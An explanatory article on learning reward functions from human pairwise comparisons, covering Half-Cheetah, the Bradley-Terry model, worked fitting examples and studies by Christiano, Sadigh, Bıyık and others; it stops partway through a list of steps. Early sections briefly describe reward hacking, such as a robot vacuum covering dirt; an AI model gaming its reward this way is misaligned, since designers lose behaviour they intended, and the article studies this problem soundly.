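# Learning reward functions from human comparisons in games and simulators, and how they compare with hand-designed rewards

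## What is a reward function, and why learn it from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Usually a person writes the formula for that reward. In preference-based reward learning, people instead watch pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair, and a second learning procedure fits a reward function that would explain their picks. Most of the research uses video games and simulated robots. One of those robots, a running creature named Half-Cheetah, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

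Half-Cheetah is a flat, two-dimensional robot with a torso, a head, a front leg and a back leg. The program that controls it is called the agent. At every step, the agent receives a description of the robot's situation, called the state, and responds with an action. According to the *Half Cheetah* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard version of the task, the state is a list of 17 numbers giving the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles, and the speeds at which these and the robot's forward position are changing. The action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thighs, shins and feet. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, and learns by adjusting it. Each step lasts 0.05 simulated seconds. An episode, or full attempt, lasts 1,000 steps (50 simulated seconds), even if the robot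 falls over.

The reward function assigns a number to each step. For Half-Cheetah it is:

reward = 1.0 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques)

A robot that covers a quarter of a metre in one step is moving at 5 metres per second and earns 5 points. Running all six motors at full torque subtracts 0.6 points. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and training pushes the agent towards policies with a high return. Training algorithms usually count distant rewards for slightly less, through a discount factor. The speed terms add up to twenty times the distance covered in metres, so a Half-Cheetah return roughly measures how far the robot got. This hand-designed reward is also the task's benchmark reward, because it comes with the environment and researchers use it to grade whatever they train there.

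### Why a reward is hard to write

Half-Cheetah's formula is about as simple as rewards get, but it still involves a judgement call. Its two features are forward speed and squared torque, with weights of 1.0 and 0.1, so each extra unit of squared torque cancels out a tenth of a metre per second of speed. The task of running doesn't determine those weights. Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah*, a variant for research on conflicting objectives, reports the two features separately and leaves the weights unspecified. For people who bring in a new robot, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a torque weight of zero and raising it as needed. Its example, a four-legged robot, uses 0.001. In practice, then, someone watches the result, changes the weight and trains again.

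The formula also leaves out most of what a person would mean by running. A cheetah that slides along on its back at 5 metres per second earns as much as one that gallops at that speed with the same torques. Because the agent learns only from the formula, training will produce the slide if it is easier to discover. This is called reward hacking, which means behaviour that raises the reward but that the designers did not want. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up.

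Their survey lists further difficulties. A reward has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, since an agent that receives nothing until it succeeds may never succeed by chance. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but these are hard to balance against the goal itself. Some outcomes should be avoided no matter what, such as the death of the patient in a simulated cancer treatment, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Small changes in such numbers can produce very different behaviour.

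All this assumes that the relevant features exist. A simulator computes Half-Cheetah's speed exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would construct that function.

A reader can get a feel for the problem by trying to write a reward for a backflip. The robot is Hopper, a single jointed leg. Paying for backward rotation is the obvious start, though the robot might collect that by rolling about on the floor. Height alone invites ordinary jumping, and a bonus for being upright goes to a robot that stands still. One could pay only for a completed flip, but an agent that has never completed one would have nothing to learn from. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017)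 includes a reward that its researchers wrote by hand for this task:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Motor power here is the torque at each joint multiplied by the speed of that joint. The formula multiplies both height and motor power by the robot's backward rotation, so they increase the reward only to the extent that the robot is turning backwards. It has no term for the landing. The researchers spent two hours on this formula and it produced a backflip, though they described it as much less elegant than the one they got from a person's comparisons.

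### Why people compare clips

A person can recognise a backflip without being able to write a reward function for it. The problem is how to put that knowledge into a form an agent can train on.

One way to show what behaviour you want is to demonstrate it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a demonstration a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice. But somebody has to be able to perform the task, and few people could steer a one-legged robot through a flip by setting its joint torques. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a harder case in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. An expert can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. If the robot produces the behaviour and the expert only judges it, everything the expert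 sees is at least physically possible for the robot.

Another way is to ask for scores. The person must then apply the same scale over hours of work, while the agent goes from twitching on the ground to running. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robots. They report this as experience from the project and give no figures for it. In a related experiment without people, they fitted one reward function to the exact total reward of each clip and another to comparisons of the same kind of clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals vary so much in size that they are hard to fit. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Wirth and colleagues point out, in favor of scores, that a rating contains more information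 than a choice between two options, if people can supply it reliably. They also cite experiments in which combining ratings and comparisons worked better.

An expert can compare either single actions or whole stretches of behaviour. To judge well which of two actions is better in a given state, she would need to foresee the long-run consequences of each. With whole stretches of behaviour, she can look at how each turned out. Wirth and colleagues judge this the least demanding kind of comparison for the expert, but the algorithm then has to work out which moments in the stretches were responsible for her preference.

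A comparison yields at most one bit of information, and a deep reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than a person can judge. Researchers therefore fit a reward function to the person's answers instead of using the answers directly. The learned reward can rate every step the agent takes with no person present. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of its joint project with OpenAI, reports that the person reviews around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. That still came to several hundred or several thousand pairs of clips per task, which Leike, Martic and Legg considered too many for real-world use.

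### Test beds and synthetic labellers

Experiments in this field use a small set of simulated environments. In Atari games, the agent sees the screen and controls a joystick, and the game score is the benchmark reward. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, is used to simulate Half-Cheetah, Hopper and other bodies that walk, swim or balance. The DeepMind Control Suite is a separate collection of movement tasks. Its cheetah has the same six driven joints as Half-Cheetah, according to MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot*, but the suite uses its own reward, so scores from the two cheetahs can't be compared. Meta-World has manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In driving simulators, the agent drives a car among other cars, and features such as speed and distance from the lane centre are easy to compute.

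Simulators are attractive for this research partly because experience in them is cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing. The roughly 5,000 comparisons used in that training took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Simulators also come with a benchmark reward that researchers can hide from the agent. They can then train the agent on comparisons alone and measure how much of the hidden reward it collects.

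Hiding the reward takes some care. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display on their Atari screens. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls, because ending it there would reveal that falling matters. They took the torque penalty out of the robot rewards, since a person watching a clip cannot see torques. They told people judging Half-Cheetah only that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. Even on this task, the standard reward formula was a poor match for what people would be judging until the researchers edited it.

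A benchmark reward also makes it possible to replace human labellers with a program, called a synthetic labeller, that adds up the benchmark reward in each of two clips and chooses the clip with the larger total. Its choices are immediate and always match the benchmark reward. This also makes experiments easier to repeat. In the 2017 robot experiments, each result with synthetic labels is an average of five training runs, while each result with human labels comes from a single run.

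Such an experiment tests only whether an algorithm can use choices to recover a formula that someone has already written, when every choice obeys that formula. It doesn't test whether people choose consistently or notice what matters in a two-second clip. Human answers can also work better than synthetic ones. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that human labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from this something it was slow to learn from the score alone.

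### From ranked robots to deep networks

Researchers used programs in place of people from early on. In the 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues, a robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm uses these rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then uses the estimate to search for the next policy to show. The researchers tested the method on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements. They aimed to keep the expert's work between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

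A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a more principled way to choose the next behaviour to show. On two small problems, driving a car up a hill and a simulated course of cancer treatment, the method needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration. The figure of 15 assumes an expert who is always consistent, because a program did the ranking. For the cancer problem, the program preferred whichever patient had the smaller sum of tumour size and drug toxicity after twelve months.

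*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used comparisons of short clips instead of whole runs. The clips were ten steps long in most tasks and a few seconds long in a bicycle simulator. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, so neither had an advantage. The expert was again a program, which chose the clip closer to what a hand-designed target policy would have done, with some random error. The learning algorithm assumed exactly this kind of expert, so the test favored it, and Christiano and colleagues later doubted whether the method would work with real human answers.

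In a 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues separate methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, methods that learn to predict the preferences, and methods that learn a numerical function of behaviour. Learned rewards belong to the third group, and they can rate new behaviour without further questions to the expert. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could in practice handle comparisons between runs with different starting states, because the expert may be responding to the starting position and not to the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues compared clips that generally began in different states, and took their results as evidence that their method can handle such comparisons.

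Their larger step was to scale up the method. Akrour's group had earlier assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, and had worked on problems with at most a handful of moving parts. Christiano and colleagues made the reward function a neural network, trained it while the agent was learning, and applied it to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games played from the screen. This took about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had used, but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs and needed only three to five seconds for each answer. Developers later applied the same approach to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

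## How do pairwise choices become reward weights?

The simplest learned reward has the same form as Half-Cheetah's formula, a weighted sum of features. A person still has to list the features, but the weights come from comparisons instead of from rounds of adjusting and retraining. Let φ be the list of a clip's feature totals and w the list of feature weights. The total reward of the clip is then

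R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For Half-Cheetah, φ would contain the clip's total forward speed and its total squared torque, and w would be (1.0, −0.1).

### The Bradley-Terry model

People sometimes pick the clip they like less, through inattention or because the two are close. The method therefore needs a rule for how likely each answer is. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It makes the chance of choosing a clip proportional to the exponential of that clip's total reward:

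P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If d = φ(A) − φ(B), the difference between the clips' features, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

Two clips with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead in reward raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

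Fitting the reward means looking for the weights that make the person's answers as probable as possible. From here on, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred clip in answer i minus those of the rejected clip, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to that answer. The probability of the whole set of answers, called the likelihood, is the product of the pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with:

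log-likelihood = −Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ))

To improve the weights, the algorithm follows the gradient, which is the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest. The derivative of −log(1 + exp(−z)) with respect to z is exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)), which is 1 − p. Since z here is w·d, and w·d changes with w at the rate d, the gradient is

gradient = Σ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

Each answer pushes the weights towards whatever the preferred clip had more of, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. An answer with a predicted probability of 99% changes almost nothing, while one with a predicted probability of 5% moves the weights by nearly the full difference between the clips.

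### A worked example

Suppose that someone judges clips of a simulated car, and that the two features are progress and jerkiness. She answers three questions:

| Answer | Preferred clip minus rejected clip (progress, jerkiness) | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | jerkiness weight > −2 × progress weight |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | jerkiness weight < −1 × progress weight |
| 3 | (3, 2) | jerkiness weight > −1.5 × progress weight |

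The last column gives the condition for w·d to be positive, which means the reward agrees with her choice. Adding the first two conditions shows that the progress weight must be positive. The first two answers then put the jerkiness weight between −2 and −1 times the progress weight, and the third narrows the range to between −1.5 and −1. So she will give up between 1 and 1.5 units of progress to avoid one unit of jerkiness.

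Weights of (1, −1.25) fall inside this range. They give her three answers probabilities of 0.68, 0.56 and 0.62, for a joint likelihood of about 0.24. Weights of (1, −3) penalise jerkiness too heavily. They give the second answer a high probability but the third only 0.05, and the joint likelihood drops to about 0.01. Weights of zero give every answer a probability of 0.5, for a joint likelihood of 0.125.

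Gradient updates can move a weight in the wrong direction before it reaches the right range. If the weights start at zero and the step size is one, the first update changes them to (2, 1), which rewards jerkiness because the clips she preferred were jerkier in total. Under these weights, her second answer has a probability of 5%, so it dominates the next update. That update lowers the jerkiness weight to 0.05, and the following one lowers it to −0.53.

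Multiplying the good weights (1, −1.25) by four gives (4, −5), which has the same ratio but a joint likelihood of 0.61. At (40, −50), the likelihood exceeds 0.999. As long as some set of weights agrees with every answer, larger weights always improve the fit, so the fitting never converges. Multiplying every reward by four does not change which policy earns the most, so an agent would have no reason to behave differently under the larger weights. The scale describes how reliably the person follows her own preferences, and three consistent answers are poor evidence that she always does. The fitting procedure therefore has to limit the scale with a prior belief about plausible weights, a penalty on large ones, or a fixed length for w.

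Fixing the length of w also involves an assumption about how carefully the person chooses. If w must have length one, the weights that best fit the three answers are about (0.89, −0.45), and these get the second answer wrong. Weights of length one can never give that answer a probability above 0.80. This amounts to assuming that the person is fairly careless and that the second answer was a slip. Many versions of the model therefore multiply w·d by a reliability factor, often written β. With β set to 4, the best-fitting weights of length one agree with all three answers.

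### Keeping a range of weights

The Bayesian version of the method keeps a probability distribution over all candidate weights w instead of a single best fit, so it also shows which other weights fit the answers nearly as well. It starts with a prior, which is the distribution before anyone has answered a question. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the probability of that answer given w, then rescales so that the total is one. The result, called the posterior, serves as the prior for the next question.

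If the only candidates for the car's weights are (1, −0.5), (1, −1.25) and (1, −3), and they start out equally probable, their probabilities after the three answers above are 52%, 46% and 2%. The answers nearly rule out the heavy penalty on jerkiness but don't clearly favor either of the other two. The light penalty is slightly ahead even though it contradicts the second answer, because the model gives a single mistake a fairly high probability. If β is 4, the same answers give (1, −1.25) a probability of 84%. How fast the posterior narrows therefore depends on how careful we assume people are.

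Reward weights can take any value, so the algorithm can't list every candidate. Instead it draws a sample of them, usually by the Metropolis method. This method starts from some w, proposes a small random change, and scores the old and new points by prior times likelihood. If the new point scores higher, the method moves there. If the new point scores half as high, it moves there with probability one half. Over many steps, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the total over all possible weights.

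The average of the sample can serve as the reward for training an agent. The spread shows which trade-offs the answers have settled. If the sampled jerkiness weights run from −0.2 to −0.9, the person should probably answer more questions before anyone trains a policy on the average. Many algorithms also use the spread to pick the next pair of clips.

### The driving study

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated car sharing a road with another car in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). The reward had five features: distance from the edges of the road, staying in a lane, closeness to the speed limit, pointing along the road, and avoiding the other car. Both clips in a pair began from the same situation, and the other car behaved the same way in both, so the person was comparing only two ways of driving. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and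 Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the study at length.

The prior spread probability evenly over all weight vectors with a length of at most one. To make sampling faster, Sadigh replaced the logistic curve with a simpler function, which doesn't change the probability of weights that agree with an answer and exponentially reduces the probability of other weights the more they disagree.

In the simulated part of the study, a synthetic labeller answered 200 questions using a hidden set of weights. Sadigh measured how closely the direction of the sampled weights matched that of the hidden ones, on a scale where the starting prior averages 0 and a perfect match is 1. After 200 answers, the posterior was concentrated near the hidden weights on all five features. It got closer when the algorithm constructed informative questions than when it chose questions by simpler methods.

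In the test with people, each participant answered ten questions, and the posterior started from a reference distribution instead of the even prior. There were no hidden weights to compare against, so participants used a seven-point scale to rate the car's driving under their learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the learned weights, but most participants ended up with very similar ones. Sadigh concluded that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to get a car that drove in their own style, and she attributed this to the features and the simulator. The common starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers provide at most ten bits of information to move the posterior away from it.

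### When the feature list leaves something out

The features are a likely cause because a linear reward can only represent preferences about the features it includes. Suppose the person judging the car also cares how close it gets to other cars, but closeness isn't a feature. When two clips have the same progress and jerkiness, d is (0, 0), and the model gives each clip a one-half probability of being chosen, whatever the weights are. The gradient is also zero, so her answers to such questions don't change the learned reward.

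When the clips do differ on the listed features, the effect on the weights depends on whether closeness is correlated with those features. If the faster clips also tend to pass close to other cars, she will reject many of them for being close, and the fit will lower the weight on progress. A car trained on that reward may drive too slowly on an empty road. If closeness is unrelated to the listed features, her answers will look erratic, and the fit will shrink all the weights as if she were careless. In both cases, more answers narrow the posterior around the wrong weights. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that the answers have settled the weights for the listed features, and the list itself may still be wrong.

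A listed feature can also be in an unhelpful form. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot arm that plays a kind of mini-golf. The two features are the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward can favour harder or softer shots, and shots further to the left or right. It can't favour a medium-strength shot at a target in the middle, because increasing a feature with a positive weight always increases the reward. The highest-reward shot therefore lies at the edge of what the robot can do. A designer could fix this by adding the distance to every target as a feature, but would need to know where the targets are.

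#### Learning an extra feature

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used the same driving simulator with four hand-written features, for lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. They added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network, to capture what the other four missed. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. They trained the network and the reward weights together to predict which clip a person would choose, using the Bradley-Terry probability.

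Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions used to fit the reward, then a standard set of 75 questions used to test it. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. Accuracy improved most for drivers whose choices the hand-written features had predicted poorly. The only driver who did not benefit was the one whose choices the original four features already predicted best.

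With the extra feature, the learned rewards also differed more from person to person. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectory was almost the same for every driver except one, who had often chosen clips of the car going backwards. With the extra feature the trajectories varied, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided the other car except the one for the driver for whom the feature had failed. Katz and colleagues inspected the trajectories themselves, so these results don't show whether the drivers would have liked them.

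A learned feature can only use the information given to the network. One driver's feature gave a high value to the area beside the other car, but it gave the same value to being in front of that car as to being behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars, which is the same either way. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the new feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The choice of clips was also a limitation. The algorithm generated them using only the four hand-written features, so it did not look for pairs that would expose a missing one.

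#### Gaussian processes

Bıyık and colleagues kept the features but dropped the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. They assumed that clips with similar features have similar rewards, and that this connection weakens as the features become less alike. An answer about two shots therefore also changes the estimated rewards of similar shots, and the model also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The reward can peak in the middle of a feature's range. The probability of an answer again depends on the difference between the two rewards, but it is calculated from the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so they approximated it with another Gaussian process centred on the most probable rewards.

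The first tests of the method used noisy synthetic labellers on a driving task and on a robot that tosses an object into a basket. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually reached the same accuracy. When the hidden reward included squares and products of the features, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's results varied widely from run to run, depending on how well a linear function approximated the hidden reward.

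The mini-golf experiment used a real robot and ten people. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, then answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five more for testing:

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the robot's final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
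| Linear reward, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy but very different ratings. A linear reward can predict a fair number of choices by getting the general direction right. But the robot plays only the shot the reward ranks highest, and for a linear reward that shot is at the edge. Prediction accuracy on a few pairs is therefore a weak guide to the behaviour a reward will produce. The task also suited the Gaussian process, because Bıyık and colleagues had picked one in which a linear reward over these two features could not favour most of the targets. They note that the Gaussian process needs a lot of computation when there are many features, and that someone still has to design those features.

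#### Reward trees

A reward tree is a set of human-readable yes-or-no rules that divides the possible situations into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf a fixed reward. For an aircraft following another, one rule might test whether the gap is under 100 metres and another whether it is over 50. With just these two rules, the tree can give a higher reward to gaps between 50 and 100 metres than to shorter or longer ones.

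Gradients can't adjust yes-or-no rules, so Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, build their trees in stages. They first use the Bradley-Terry model to give every complete run a score, ignoring what happened inside it. They then set each leaf's reward to the average score per step of the runs that passed through it, weighted by how long each run stayed there. To grow the tree, the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, then removes rules that contribute little. As new runs and comparisons come in, it regrows the tree from scratch, because keeping the old tree tended to preserve poor early rules.

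On three simulated aircraft-handling tasks, Bewley and colleagues found trees broadly competitive with neural networks, even though the trees had only about 20 leaves. With a tree that small, a designer can trace a strange reward back to the runs that produced it. But the averaging step is crude, because a situation that good runs happen to pass through gets a high reward whether or not it is why people liked those runs.

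### Starting from a demonstration

Early comparisons are inefficient whatever form the reward takes. With a uniform prior, the learner uses its first questions to find out roughly what the person wants. Even a clumsy demonstration contains much more information than a single answer.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built the prior from demonstrations. They assumed that a person is more likely to demonstrate a run the more reward it earns, so they multiplied the probability of each candidate w by exp(β w·φ), where φ holds the features of the demonstrated run. If the prior starts out uniform, this favours weights that would give the demonstration a high reward. The factor β represents the demonstrator's skill, and a low value changes the prior only slightly. Comparisons then update this prior in the usual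 way. The formula is a simplification because it leaves out how much reward other possible runs could have earned under the same weights.

Palan and colleagues tested this on simulated driving, a lunar lander and a robot arm reaching for a goal. For each task, they picked a hidden set of weights and had a program generate demonstrations from them. One demonstration followed by ten comparisons brought the learned weights as close to the hidden ones as comparisons alone did after 30 in driving, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. On the arm task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, where extra ones made the prior more confident about the wrong weights.

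In a second experiment, 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One applied inverse reinforcement learning to five demonstrations, and the other combined one demonstration with 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had chosen these amounts so that the two systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. The real participants, however, judged the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task when the researchers moved the goal and the block to new positions. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal, because the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the block. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, a difficulty the simulated user did not have.

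Even a skilled demonstration may not show how the person wants the robot to behave. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people don't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they do. Comparisons made after the demonstration can correct for this because the person is judging the robot's behaviour rather than her own. The software library in Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh's *APReL* uses the same order. Optional demonstrations set the initial distribution, and comparisons update it.

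The participants with the robot arm preferred the combined system overall but did not find it significantly easier to use. The computer needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One participant also found it hard to tell what a comparison was about, and wanted the system to point out, for example, which of the two runs avoided the block better.

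## How is a reward network trained while the agent learns?

A weighted sum of features only works if someone can list the features, and in an Atari game nobody can say in advance which patterns of pixels should count. Christiano and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, called a reward model, that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. For the simulated robots, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units that took the robot's observation and action as input. For Atari, it was an image-processing network that took the last four frames as input so that it could detect movement. The policy is a second network, and both networks start with random weights and improve together.

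### Three processes at once

Training consists of three processes:

1. The agent acts in the environment. The reward model gives each step a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The system cuts short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. She picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

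The agent acts and learns, a person compares clips of its behavior, and the reward network trains on the person's answers, all at the same time. The agent receives updated versions of the reward network as it learns, and never waits for an answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this essential for practical use, because the person doesn't have to be present all the time.

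Because the reward network is updated while the agent learns, the agent trains on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which update the policy from freshly collected behaviour and then discard it, so rewards from an outdated model aren't reused. They kept the usual settings for these algorithms, except that on the robots they adjusted the bonus for trying varied actions, because a policy that has settled into a routine explores too little to respond when the reward changes.

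People also have to keep labeling new clips as the agent trains. Clips of a robot twitching on the ground contain no information about which ways of galloping are better, and the agent produces galloping clips only after some training. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task and the agent did poorly.

### From a label on a clip to a reward for each step

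The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The link between them is a sum. The reward model rates each step of a clip, the ratings add up to the clip's total R, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two totals into a predicted probability P that she prefers clip A. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between the predictions and her answers:

loss = −[μ(A) log P + μ(B) log(1 − P)]

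If she chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a clear choice like this, the loss is the negative log-likelihood from the linear case. For a tie, both values are one half, and the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal. The system discards pairs that she couldn't compare.

Raising the reward of any step in a clip by a small amount raises the clip's total by the same amount. A single comparison therefore pushes the reward of every step in the preferred clip up, and of every step in the rejected clip down, with the same strength, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the person's choice. The network can learn to tell the good moments in a clip from the dull ones only when the same kinds of moment appear in different clips.

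Take a simplified game of Pong with three kinds of moment, in which the paddle returns the ball, waits, or misses. Each clip has three steps, and all rewards start at zero:

| Answer | Return | Wait | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait, return preferred to wait, wait, wait | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wait, wait, wait preferred to wait, wait, miss | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Net count | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Each entry is the number of appearances in the preferred clip minus the number in the rejected one. Each answer has a predicted probability of one half, so an update with a step size of one multiplies these counts by one half. The rewards become 0.5 for a return, 0 for waiting and −0.5 for a miss, although nobody labelled individual moments. In a real game no two frames are exactly alike, but the network tends to give similar frames similar rewards, so an answer also changes the reward of frames that nobody has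 judged.

The reward model can't separate moments that always occur together. If the paddle moves upwards before every return in the labelled clips, the labeller's answers are consistent with her liking either the movement or the return, and the model may reward both.

Shorter clips would make it easier to tell which part of a clip explains a person's preference, and single-frame clips would remove the ambiguity. But on the robot tasks, single frames gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. People need some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

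### Safeguards for a small set of labels

Each robot experiment with human feedback used 700 labels, and each Atari experiment used 5,500. A neural network can memorise that many labels without learning anything that applies to new clips, and the agent will then train on the network's outputs for those clips even if they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards against this.

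They trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared more than once and others were missing. The reward was the average of the three outputs, which reduced the effect of any one network's quirks. They also used disagreement among the three to help choose the next pairs of clips.

The algorithm held back 1/e of the answers, about 37%, to test each network. A network that predicts its training answers far better than the held-out ones is memorising them, so the algorithm also penalised large network weights, which makes the learned function smoother. It kept adjusting this penalty so that the loss on held-out answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training answers.

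A third safeguard deals with human error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. But people press the wrong key at some constant rate, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers will favour either clip, so the probability used in the loss becomes

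P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

Suppose that the reward model gives clip A a 99.9% chance of winning and the person presses the key for B. Without the adjustment, her answer has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 6.9. With it, the probability is about 0.051 and the loss is 3.0. The effect on the update is much larger:

| Model's probability P for the clip she chose | Strength of the push, unadjusted | Strength of the push, adjusted |
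|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.018 |

The adjusted figures come from differentiating −log P′ with respect to the difference in total reward. A mildly surprising answer still has about as much influence as an ordinary one, but the answer that contradicts the model's confident prediction has 98% less. The adjustment also reduces the influence of correct answers when the model is confidently wrong, so it takes many of them to change the model's prediction.

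The assumed rate of 10% random answers seems about right, or slightly low. Random answers are correct half the time, so 5% of all answers would be wrong. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that people made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers in later Atari experiments.

As with feature weights, comparisons don't fix the scale of the reward, and here they don't fix its level either. Adding one point to every step adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted preference stays the same. The scale can also drift during training, and deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and set its standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This let them use training settings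 that already worked with ordinary rewards.

Finally, the rate of labelling falls over time. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and after T steps the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The labelling rate falls to half its initial value after two million steps and a tenth after 18 million. Early labels are valuable because a bad reward model can send the agent in a wrong direction, and it may not recover. Later labels are still necessary because the agent keeps reaching new situations. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that thousands of judgements of the agent's early, unskilled play didn't outweigh the new ones.

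### Demonstrations first

The agent in this scheme still has to stumble on something worth preferring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, and an agent that moves at random produces clips with nothing to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent recordings of an expert human player. Their procedure starts as follows:

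1. The policy learns to imitate the expert.
2. The imitating agent plays, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of its clips.
3. In some experiments, the system pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the expert's play and automatically labels the expert's clip as better. This adds 1,000 labels without any human work.
4. The reward model trains on these labels, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards attached.

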